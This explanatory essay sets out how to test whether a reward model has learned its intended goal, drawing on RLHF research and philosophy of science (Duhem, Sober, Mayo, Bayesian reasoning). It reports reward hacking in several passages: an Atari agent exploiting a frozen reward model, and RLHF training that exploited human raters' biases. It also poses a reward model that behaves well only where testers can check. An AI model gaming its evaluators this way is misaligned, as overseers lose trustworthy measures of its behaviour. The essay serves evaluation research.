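# How to test whether a reward model has learned the intended goal

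## What a reward model is and what is claimed of it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Developers use it to train another AI system, called the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the reward model has learned from human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the early uses of RLHF were in control problems and that it became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

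Developers train a second network to supply the reward because most goals are hard to write down. If the task is a maths problem with a known answer, a few lines of code can check the result and assign the reward, but no such check exists for a kind reply or a fair summary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly fits the task will often produce behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the person wanted. Yet almost anyone can look at two attempts and say which went better.

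Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A network learned to predict their choices. A simulated robot or game-playing agent trained on the network's predictions while the contractors compared new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

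Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this into a general programme in which the reward model learns *what* to achieve and the policy learns *how* to achieve it. The paper explicitly assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The split is attractive because anyone who understands the reward model knows what the policy is being pushed towards, but this helps only if someone can find out what the reward model has learned.

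### From choices to scores

The usual bridge between choices and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 is then

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If answer 1 has a reward of 2 and answer 2 has a reward of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so it predicts that people choose answer 1 about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

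To train a reward model, engineers typically take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, the score. They then train it on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which is better. A formula turns the two scores into a probability for the answer labelled better, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss. The loss is about 0.31 when that answer scores 1 point higher than the other and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so training moves the scores towards agreement with the labels.

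Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, adding a constant to all the rewards for that prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 for a piece of medical advice and 2 for a poem therefore does not show that the advice is better than the poem. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the thing one actually wants.

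Some labels come from another AI system instead of a person. Some reward models, called generative reward models, are language models that write out a judgement before giving their verdict. The reasoning behind the claim is the same for both variants.

### Where a gap can open

The people responsible convey their intended goal to the trained policy in four steps: raters make judgements based on the goal, those judgements are recorded as labels, the reward model is trained on the labels, and the policy is trained using the reward model.

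The intended goal is what people want the system to achieve, as they would judge it with full information and time, which raters lack. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which human evaluators rated a language model's performance 9.4 points higher after RLHF, while a reference score standing in for the truth fell by 1.8. Random rating errors would not produce that pattern, and the paper attributes it to biases in human evaluation that the training exploited.

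A rater can also judge correctly but record the judgement wrongly. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Under that assumption, predicted agreement never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward. The label also records little of the rater's judgement. According to Lambert, the common practice is to reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", so a narrow preference looks the same as an overwhelming one. The data usually omit the rater's reasons.

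That matters at the next hand-over, because any feature that correlates with the labels will help a network predict them. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector that has seen cows only on grass and fails when one stands on sand. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with answers. A user has frozen during a presentation, and a generative reward model compares a sympathetic reply in bullet points with a clinical one in a single paragraph. The model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its written judgement attributes this choice to the bullet points. If the judgement accurately describes what drove the verdict, the model will also score a cold reply highly when it has bullet points.

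A policy trained on a reward model can fail in two ways. One is reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting faults in the reward model, without doing correspondingly well at the intended goal. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from an Atari game. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model climbed while its score in the actual game plummeted, and they could see this only because the game has its own score. The other failure is what Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap. Even if the reward is sound, the policy may not learn the behavior it rewards, because it explored too little or training stalled. Bad behavior by the policy is therefore not enough to show that the reward model is faulty.

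### Reward model, value model and policy

Many training set-ups also include a value model, which is easy to confuse with the reward model because it too returns a number for a piece of text. A standard reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a value model estimates the total future reward to expect from an unfinished answer, given how the policy will continue it.

A finished proof might earn a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If the policy correctly completes a particular half-written proof 80% of the time, the value of that half-written proof is 0.8. If more training raises the success rate to 95%, the value rises to 0.95, though neither the text nor the standard of correctness has changed. The value model's target therefore changes as the policy changes, whereas a reward model is fitted to a fixed set of labels.

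A value model's estimate can therefore be wrong either because the rewards it learned from were wrong or because, even with correct rewards, it forecast the policy's behaviour incorrectly. *VRPO* (2025) describes how noise in the reward spreads into the estimates of how much each word contributed, so that training emphasises the wrong words.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating errors in the value model's forecasts. They used maths problems where software checks the final answer, so there is little doubt about the reward. To find the true value of a partial answer, they had the policy complete it repeatedly and counted the successes. In one answer, the policy went from a correct line (at a = 0, sin²x = 0) to the false claim that x = 0 is the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.992 at that step, but the value model's estimate rose by 0.036. Over the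 whole sample, the value model got the direction of such changes right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Noise in counting successes probably doesn't explain this by itself. In a separate comparison with the policy held fixed, Wang and colleagues also looked only at changes that stood out from the noise, and a standard value model still reached just 51.19%. *VinePPO* (2024) had already found that value networks perform poorly at the later steps of an answer, and suggested that those steps resemble the training data less.

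An odd output from a value model is weak evidence about the goal until someone has ruled out a bad forecast. Testing whether training rewards the right thing means examining the reward model.

### Three claims under one name

"The reward model has learned the intended goal" is too loose to test. The *tracking hypothesis* is the claim that the model's scores follow the intended goal over a stated range of cases, and it comes in at least three strengths, which people tend to run together:

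- The *test-pair claim*: on a given set of test pairs, the model gives the higher score to the answer that is better by the intended goal.
- The *policy-answer claim*: the model does the same for the answers that a policy trained on it will produce.
- The *training claim*: a policy trained on the model does well by the intended goal.

Most published scores for reward models concern the test-pair claim. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the relevant measure, accuracy, as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the "ground truth reward", an unknown function that encodes what people want. Accuracy is always relative to a distribution of pairs, so it is evidence about the test-pair claim when the pairs come from a benchmark, and about the policy-answer claim when they come from the policy's own output.

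Those two distributions can differ greatly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of just ten pieces, so any set of test pairs covers only a tiny fraction of them. Training also changes which answers the policy produces. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as the policy evolves, its answers move into ever more distant regions of this space, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

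The test-pair claim may not even make the training claim likely. Lai and colleagues directly compared two generative reward models with nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2%, and RRM-32B scored 74.7, 88.5 and 65.1%, so the benchmarks gave no reason to prefer either. The researchers then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its average score collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

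They explain the collapse by saying that RRM-32B more often reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. On the three benchmarks, 59.0, 36.7 and 62.4% of its correct verdicts had a rationale that did not match the reference, compared with 40.0, 20.1 and 36.9% for Qwen3-14B. This explanation is less certain than the collapse, because another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, both wrote the reference rationales and judged the match, and a written rationale may not reveal what produced the verdict. But the collapse alone shows that a reward model's accuracy does not guarantee a good policy.

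Razin and colleagues reach the same conclusion by proof. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the speed of training depends on how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to give. A reward model could rank every possible answer correctly but give 0.50 and 0.51 to the two answers the policy nearly always writes, with large differences only among answers it almost never writes. The training signal would then be close to nil. Their theorem states that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which improvement, as measured by the ground truth, takes arbitrarily long, and an almost wholly inaccurate one under which it is faster. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters are broadly consistent with it. Since the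 accurate model in the theorem ranks all pairs correctly, including the policy's own answers, the training claim can fail within a limited training run even when the policy-answer claim holds.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors don't harm training and a few even help it, so a reward model that ranks a fair number of answers wrongly can still produce a good policy. I don't think this makes test pairs useless.

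*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, a use that involves no further training. For RLHF, it reports that the result also depends on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model.

All three claims refer to the intended goal, which no one testing them can look up. The definition of accuracy assumes a ground truth reward, and in practice a benchmark's labels take its place. Those labels came from raters or other models, through the same hand-overs that made the reward model doubtful in the first place. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose splitting the intention into many specific requirements, keeping some out of training, and measuring how often the system violates those. Under their assumptions, this gives rigorous evidence about requirements of the kind sampled,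 but they say that choosing requirements that capture the intention remains an open problem. This leaves the question of how to check that a reward model follows the intended goal without assuming, somewhere in the check, that it does.

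## Why a test never examines the reward model alone

Suppose a reward model prefers the answer labelled better in 70% of test pairs. Counting the other 30% as errors assumes that their labels are correct, and anyone who trusts the model can reply that many of those labels are wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics at the turn of the twentieth century. A hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work, which philosophers call *auxiliary assumptions*. When the prediction fails, physicists learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

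The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts one of Duhem's examples, the dispute over whether light is a stream of particles or a wave. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory the reverse. The physicist Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds, and physicists concluded from the result that light is faster in air. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory's central idea, that light consists of particles. The prediction had also relied on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles, and he thought physicists could have changed those assumptions instead.

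Duhem confined his argument to theoretical physics. In the mid-twentieth century, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge, and it is now known as the Duhem-Quine problem. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges. A surprising experience forces a change somewhere, but a person can keep any particular belief by making large enough changes elsewhere, if necessary by treating the experience as a hallucination or revising logic. Quine knew that people rarely go that far, but he attributed this to their preference for simple theories and small changes, and denied that evidence alone determines which belief to give up. On this view, test results alone cannot prove a developer wrong for blaming every bad result on the labels.

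Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required replacing Newton's theory with Einstein's general relativity.

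### The assumptions behind an accuracy score

To read an accuracy score as the share of cases in which the reward model follows the intended goal, testers have to assume at least four things:

- *The labels match the intended goal.* If a rater marks the worse answer as better, a sound model loses a point and a model that shares the rater's bias gains one.
- *The pairs resemble the cases that matter.* A model can do well on short factual questions and badly on the long answers that a trained policy writes.
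- *The test pairs were not in the training data.* A model that has already seen them may reproduce the labels from memory.
- *The scoring rule is right.* If the testers' code counted ties as successes, a model that gave every answer the same score would reach 100%. The code must also compare only answers to the same prompt.

Testers of a value model must also assume that a particular policy will finish the answer. In the earlier example of the half-written proof, the estimate of 0.8 was right for the policy that the value model learned from, but it would look 0.15 too low to testers who checked it with the improved policy.

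### What wrong labels do to the score

The effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. Write *a* for the model's true accuracy, measured against the intended goal and not against the labels. Write *e* for the share of labels that are wrong, and assume for the moment that these errors are independent of the model's own. A pair has only two answers, so the model and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

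observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

An observed accuracy of 70% is therefore consistent with a true accuracy of 70% if the labels are perfect, (0.70 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.30), or about 79%, if 15% of the labels are wrong, and 100% if 30% are wrong. A larger test set would make the observed figure more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations, because the formula would still have two unknowns, the true accuracy and the share of wrong labels.

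Comparisons between models are more reliable. With 15% label error, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would agree with the labels 78% and 71% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the order stays the same, as it does for any label error below 50%.

All of this depends on the errors being independent, which they may not be if the training and test labels come from the same kind of rater. If those raters favour a confident tone, the model can learn to favour it too and then repeat their mistakes on the test.

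If the labels are right 80% of the time and the model copies them exactly, agreement is 100% although the model's true accuracy is 80%. A model that always preferred the better answer would agree with these labels only 80% of the time, so the test would rank it below the copy. An 80% accurate model can score anywhere from 60% to 100% against these labels, depending on how far its errors overlap with theirs, and would score 68% if the errors were independent. Interpreting a passed test therefore depends on the auxiliary assumptions as much as interpreting a failed one does.

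### When a result can separate the model from the labels

Testing reward models would have little point if testers could always choose freely what to blame for a result. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, argues that such free choice is the exception in science. He argues against holism, the view that evidence bears on groups of beliefs and cannot single out a member. *Nondistributive holism* is the claim that evidence supports or undermines only the whole group, so testers could conclude nothing from the 70% score about the reward model by itself. *Distributive holism* is the claim that evidence can affect the members but must affect them all in the same way, so testers could lose confidence in the model only if they also lost confidence in the labels.

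Sober's counterexample is a medical test. Two companies, one in Madison and one in Middleton, each develop a kit for detecting tuberculosis. To find out how reliable its kit is, each company tries it on 1,000 people whom it knows to have the disease and 1,000 whom it knows to be free of it. The Madison kit gives a positive result for 997 of the people with tuberculosis and 2 of the others, and the Middleton kit for 990 and 5. A man called Newman then takes a test, and the result is positive. Nobody knows whether he has the disease or which company made his kit. The probability of a positive result in each case is:

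| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 997/1000 | 990/1000 |
| Newman does not have it | 2/1000 | 5/1000 |

Sober relies on the law of likelihood. Under this law, a result favours the hypothesis that made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. A positive result is about 500 times (997/2) as probable with tuberculosis as without it if the kit came from Madison, and 198 times (990/5) as probable if it came from Middleton. Newman's result therefore strongly favours tuberculosis whichever kit he used.

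The result gives almost no information about the kit. If Newman has tuberculosis, it favours Madison by a ratio of 997/990, barely more than 1. If he doesn't, it favours Middleton by 5/2. Without knowing whether he is ill, no one can say which of the two it favours. Sober never needs to know how probable it was beforehand that Newman had the disease.

He also gives a more realistic version, in which everyone knows that the kit came from Madison but its error rates are only estimates. Newman's result should then shift the estimates a little, in a direction that depends on whether he is ill. But Newman is one person added to 2,000, so his result is still much stronger evidence about his health than about the kit.

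Both forms of holism are claims about all evidence, so one counterexample refutes them. But Duhem's starting point, that a hypothesis is never tested alone, still holds. A positive result would mean nothing without some information about the kit's error rates, which the companies got from 2,000 people whose health they already knew.

Sober also accepts that in some cases the evidence cannot separate the parts. He takes an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which a measuring device indicates that the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°. Space may be curved, or it may be flat and pervaded by forces that distort the measurement. The measurement fits both explanations equally well.

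An observed agreement of 70% can have the same structure. The formula for label error predicts the following agreement for two possible accuracies and two possible error rates:

| | No label errors | 30% label errors |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy 100% | 100% | 70% |
| True accuracy 70% | 70% | 58% |

If a reward model agrees with 70% of the test labels, the model may be perfect and 30% of the labels wrong, or the labels may be perfect and the model only 70% accurate. Testing another ten thousand pairs would not show which is true, because both cases would still produce about 70% agreement. Testers need to check the labels separately. If experts relabel a sample and establish that at most 5% of the labels are wrong, 70% agreement implies that the model's true accuracy is between 70% and 72%, as long as the model's errors are independent of the label errors.

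The labels don't have to be perfect for this to work. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that tests use auxiliary assumptions as tools, which have to be reliable, and that Duhem was wrong to treat them as premises, which have to be true. How reliable a tool must be depends on its use. With the same labels, which are wrong at most 5% of the time, an observed accuracy of 94% is compatible with any true accuracy from 94% to 99%. We can therefore use those labels to identify a mediocre model, but not to distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

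Checking the labels also tests their accuracy only on the kinds of cases checked. Sober compares the tuberculosis kits to Galileo's telescope. Galileo first pointed it at flags on approaching ships and inscriptions on distant buildings, where he could confirm what he saw, and then at Jupiter. Sober grants that people at the time could reasonably wonder whether the telescope was as trustworthy at that much greater distance. The same doubt arises if experts check labels on easy questions and testers then rely on labels for hard ones, where the error rate may well be higher.

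In *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, Boge develops a more recent form of holism that helps show how much an untested range matters. He writes about broad scientific theories, but he starts from a rule of probability that holds for any claim, which is that a claim cannot be more probable than something it implies. The claim that a reward model follows the intended goal on all medical questions implies that it does so on questions about rare diseases. If a tester gives the claim about rare diseases a probability of 0.6 and no result changes it, the claim about all medical questions can never be more probable than 0.6, however well the model does on common diseases.

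Good results on common diseases would ordinarily lend some support to the claim that the reward model also follows the intended goal on other diseases. On Boge's account, they don't support that claim if a rival hypothesis without it fits the results equally well. For example, the model might follow the goal on common diseases but reward a confident tone on rare ones. Someone who finds this hypothesis far-fetched will want to give the good results more weight, but then has to say what that judgement is based on.

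### Two ways to share the blame

Bayesians express such judgements by giving each hypothesis a probability, called the prior, before the result arrives and revising it afterwards with Bayes's theorem. In 1979 Jon Dorling applied this method to Duhem's problem, using the nineteenth-century puzzle of why the moon appeared to be speeding up. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory predicted the effect, but Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. The prediction also relied on the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up that assumption.

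Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, works through Dorling's numbers. A scientist starts with a probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary assumption, and treats the two as independent. The observation rules out that both are right. Dorling supposes that the observation was 50 times as probable if the auxiliary assumption was wrong as it was if only Newton's theory was wrong.

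| Combination | Prior | Relative probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory right, auxiliary wrong | 0.36 | 50 | 18 |
| Theory wrong, auxiliary right | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | 50 | 2 |

The products add up to 20.06. Newton's theory is right only in the first row, so its new probability is 18/20.06, or 0.897, hardly less than before. The auxiliary assumption is right only in the second row, and its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

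In 2001 Michael Strevens published a Bayesian treatment that isolates the effect of learning only that the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. This amounts to putting the same number in every row of the third column. The probability of Newton's theory would then fall to 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, and that of the auxiliary assumption to 0.13. The priors alone determine how far each probability falls, so swapping them would make the theory's fall further.

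Sober objects that such priors often have no objective basis. A doctor may know how common tuberculosis is in the population Newman comes from, but there is no comparable way to find the probability of Newton's theory given that there are seven planets. If the number just expresses a scientist's opinion, no one else has a reason to assign the blame the same way. The third column has a similar problem, because "Newton's theory is wrong" covers many rival theories, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets.

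The tracking hypothesis, that a reward model's scores follow the intended goal, is in much the same position as Newton's theory. A tester can't simply base the prior for this hypothesis on the share of earlier reward models that had learned the intended goal, because whether each of those models had learned it was also an open question.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, had already shown that his result depends less on the priors than it seems to. If the scientist initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to Newton's theory and 0.9 to the auxiliary assumption, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary assumption falls to 0.067 despite starting higher. This happens because very few rivals of Newton's theory could explain the moon's motion either. Dorling contrasts this case with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would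 decline over the long run. Plausible rival theories made an improvement likely, so the improvement counted heavily against Marx's theory.

Dorling answers the charge that the priors decide everything, but his answer depends on the judgement about rivals. Mayo points out that a scientist who swapped the theory and the auxiliary assumption throughout the calculation would blame the theory instead, and Bayes's theorem would allow that too.

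With reward models, people can often discuss the judgement about rival hypotheses in concrete terms. If a model keeps preferring long answers that the labels mark as worse, the rival hypothesis that its scores follow length predicts exactly this. This case is more like Marx's than Newton's, so Dorling's analysis doesn't give developers a general reason to blame the labels.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, rejects the Bayesian approach altogether. She distinguishes having positive grounds to blame an auxiliary assumption from being unable to rule it out as the cause. Dorling's figure of 0.003 implies that the auxiliary assumption was almost certainly false, but in Mayo's view the moon's motion showed at most that no one could yet blame Newton's theory.

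Her own account, *error statistics*, uses probability to describe how often a testing procedure would mislead people. A claim passes a *severe* test if it fits the result and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. Anyone who blames an auxiliary assumption has to severely test that accusation too, and confidence in the main hypothesis doesn't count as evidence for it. Duhem had compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take a patient apart as a watchmaker takes apart a watch. Mayo replies that a doctor can still test for strep throat without considering every other illness that might explain the symptoms.

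She illustrates this with the solar eclipse of 1919. Astronomers found that starlight passing near the sun bent by more than Newton's law allowed, and Newton's defenders looked for other causes. One proposed that cooling in the moon's shadow had acted as a lens. This effect would have required a large drop in temperature, which nobody observed, so the proposal failed.

One set of photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton's prediction. Eddington, one of the astronomers who organised the expeditions, discounted it because the photographs showed a serious change of focus. The researchers traced this to the sun's heat distorting a mirror, but they didn't know precisely enough how large the change was to correct for it. Discounting the photographs could look like special pleading for Einstein, whose theory predicted twice as much bending, but even Newton's supporters could not fault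 the reasoning.

Developers who blame the labels for a 70% score face the same demand. Suppose all the labels are right, and the developers ask new raters, who are wrong 10% of the time, to review only the pairs where the model and the label disagree. In a test of 1,000 pairs, these raters would wrongly overturn about 30 of the 300 disputed labels, and the score would rise to 73%. This procedure finds label errors even when there are none, so the test is not severe. If the same raters reviewed all 1,000 pairs without knowing the model's choices, they would also overturn about 70 of the 700 undisputed labels, and the score would fall to 66%.

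A proposed cause must also be large enough to explain the disagreement. If careful experts find that 5% of the labels are wrong, label errors can account for at most 5 percentage points of the 30% disagreement.

Bayesians can also use such a check. Suppose it raises the probability that the labels are sound to 0.95, and the tester starts with a probability of 0.6 for the tracking hypothesis. If the test then fails, the tracking hypothesis and the soundness of the labels can't both hold. If the failure is equally probable under each of the other three combinations, the probability of the tracking hypothesis falls to 0.07, while the probability that the labels are sound falls only to 0.88.

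The two accounts differ most when nobody has checked the labels. The Bayesian calculation still produces a number, which may rest on little more than opinion, whereas Mayo accepts that there may be no justified way to assign blame. Withholding a verdict seems safer for developers, who have a stake in the model. To reach a verdict, they need evidence about the labels that doesn't depend on trusting the reward model. Sober required this kind of independent support for auxiliary assumptions in 1999.

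## When an assumption counts as independently supported

Sober set out the requirement in *Testability* (1999). He argues from the claim that we can test a hypothesis only against a specific rival, and that a result favours whichever of the two made it more probable. A positive pregnancy test is evidence of pregnancy because pregnant women usually test positive and other women rarely do. If the kit gave everyone a positive result, every pregnant woman would test positive, but the result would not be evidence of pregnancy.

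His next premise, from Duhem, is that a hypothesis usually predicts a result only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. Here, those assumptions are about how the test strip reacts to a hormone and how often the strip fails.

These assumptions also need support that does not presuppose either rival hypothesis. A manufacturer can measure a pregnancy test's error rates on women whose condition it already knows, as the makers of the tuberculosis kits did, so a doctor can rely on those rates without assuming anything about whether a new patient is pregnant. But if the doctor concludes that a strip was faulty because it gave a negative result for a patient they were sure was pregnant, that conclusion depends on the hypothesis the strip was supposed to test.

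Inventing an assumption to make a hypothesis fit a result does not test the hypothesis. Suppose a reward model prefers a rude answer to a polite one. Its developers could add the assumption that this user wanted to be insulted, and the hypothesis that the model follows the intended goal would then predict the result. They could even add the statement "if the model follows the intended goal, it prefers this rude answer", and they could write a similar statement for any other result. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its second half is true, so anyone who has seen the result could claim to know that this statement is true. The support for an assumption must therefore not depend on the result it is used to interpret.

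Sober was criticising the hypothesis that an intelligent designer made living things. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued against it by pointing to the panda's thumb, a clumsy enlarged wrist bone, and saying that a competent designer would have done better. Sober replies that Gould and the people Gould was criticising both assumed something about what the designer wanted, without independent evidence. Likewise, a tester who calls it a fault when a reward model gives a blunt answer a high score needs independent evidence that people wanted a gentler one.

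One version of the design hypothesis does make definite predictions. In this version, a trickster designer makes every organism look exactly as it would if it had evolved. Every observation is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so no fossil can favour either one. Biologists can still test evolution against other rivals. A reward model that follows the intended goal in every case testers can present, and something else in all other cases, would be a trickster of this kind.

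The difficulty with Reichenbach's triangle, which fits both curved space and flat space with distorting forces, lies instead in the auxiliary assumption. He imagined *universal forces*, which distort all materials equally and which no shield can block. To test flat space against curved space, a physicist would have to know whether such forces exist. But they would distort the rulers too, so the physicist could detect them only by comparing measurements with the true geometry, which is the point in dispute. The two geometries may therefore not be testable against each other, although the measurement does count against flat space *without* universal forces. Labels would be in the same position if everyone who could ever check them shared the same bias.

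Lutz (2010) argues in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability* that Sober's conditions on auxiliary assumptions are so weak that almost any theory would count as testable. Others have found the conditions too strict, but Lutz (2011) replies in *Auxiliary Assumptions, Unification, and Intelligent Design* that their counterexamples rest on misunderstandings. Leniency matters less for reward models, because few people doubt that the tracking hypothesis can be tested. Developers mostly want to know how strongly a particular result supports it, which requires numbers.

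### One score under three sets of assumptions

Suppose a tester has 20 pairs of answers, each with one labeled correct and one labeled incorrect, and the reward model prefers the one labeled correct in 19 pairs. The tracking hypothesis predicts that the model will prefer the correct answer 95% of the time. The rival hypothesis is that the model just ranks answers by length.

The rival hypothesis's prediction depends on how often the correct answer is longer. A model that ranks by length will agree with correct labels 90% of the time if the correct answer is longer in 90% of the pairs, but only 50% of the time if it is longer in half of them. When a model agrees with each label with probability *p*, the chance of exactly 19 agreements in 20 is 20 × p¹⁹ × (1 − p).

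The problem could also be in the labels. Suppose the correct answer is longer in half of the pairs, but the raters judged by length and marked the longer answer as correct 95% of the time. A model that ranks by length would agree with 95% of the labels, while a model that follows the intended goal would agree with only 50%.

| Assumptions | Chance of 19 in 20 if the model tracks the goal | Chance if it ranks by length | What the result favours |
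|---|---|---|---|
| Labels correct, correct answer longer in 90% of pairs | 0.377 | 0.270 | Tracking, by 1.4 to 1 |
| Labels correct, length balanced | 0.377 | 0.000019 | Tracking, by about 20,000 to 1 |
| Labels follow length, length balanced | 0.000019 | 0.377 | Length, by about 20,000 to 1 |

The same 19 agreements can be almost worthless, very strong evidence for the tracking hypothesis, or equally strong evidence against it.

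More data from the lopsided set would help, but slowly. A tester would need about 590 pairs, with the same 95% agreement, to match the 20 balanced pairs. This estimate also assumes that the correct answer is longer in exactly 90% of pairs. If it were longer in 95%, both hypotheses would predict the same score, and more pairs would not separate them.

These calculations use only the total score. A tester who also records the lengths can look at the pairs in which the correct answer is shorter. A model that ranks strictly by length gets all of those wrong, so one success among them refutes the hypothesis that the model ranks this way. But a set of 20 lopsided pairs contains only about two such pairs, and one success would not refute the looser hypothesis that length strongly influences the ranking without fully determining it.

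The tester can check whether the lengths are balanced with a word counter, which is accurate whichever hypothesis is true. The labels are harder to check. Software can often confirm the answer to a maths problem, but for an essay the tester needs other evidence that length did not sway the raters.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the tester's confidence in the labels. Suppose the pairs are balanced and the tester thinks it 90% likely that the labels are correct and 10% likely that they follow length, whichever hypothesis about the model is true. The probability of 19 agreements is then about 0.9 × 0.377, or 0.34, if the model tracks the goal, and about 0.1 × 0.377, or 0.038, if it ranks by length. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, down from 20,000. Raising the tester's confidence in the labels to 99% would increase the ratio to about 99, but adding more test pairs would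 barely change it, so a team in this position should spend its money on checking the labels.

Even a ratio of 20,000 applies only to the two hypotheses compared. If the correct answer also sounds more confident in 95% of the balanced pairs, a model that ranks by confident tone would do as well as one that tracks the goal. To tell the two models apart, the tester would need pairs in which the wrong answer often sounds more confident.

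### The gauge that is its own witness

Support for an assumption can look independent when it isn't. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right, and she does the same with every other reading. After many readings, she infers from her perfect record of matches that the gauge is reliable, but she would have the same record if the gauge were broken.

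Vogel meant this as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. If the gauge happens to be reliable, reliabilism seems to justify every step, yet the conclusion is too easy to reach. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum points out that Roxanne doesn't need repeated readings. If she already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, a single reading would be enough for her to "establish" that it is always right.

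Cohen raises the same problem for colour vision. As *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* describes it, someone looks at a series of coloured cards, concludes each time that the card has the colour it appears to have, and infers that their colour vision is reliable. Cohen grants that this person learns a little, because unstable colours would have been a warning sign. But if red things always looked green, the procedure would not reveal it.

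The distinction between erratic and systematic faults also applies to reward models. Developers can score the same answer twice, or present a pair in both orders to a model that compares answers side by side. If the result changes, they have found a fault without any outside evidence. These checks will not catch a systematic fault, such as always preferring the longer answer, because the results will be consistent.

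Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows a *no-lose investigation*, except in odd cases such as those involving memory loss. In a no-lose investigation, the investigator starts with no justification for a claim, but knows that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true and can never justify its denial. Titelbaum doesn't object to all circularity, since people also rely partly on past perception when they trust their eyes.

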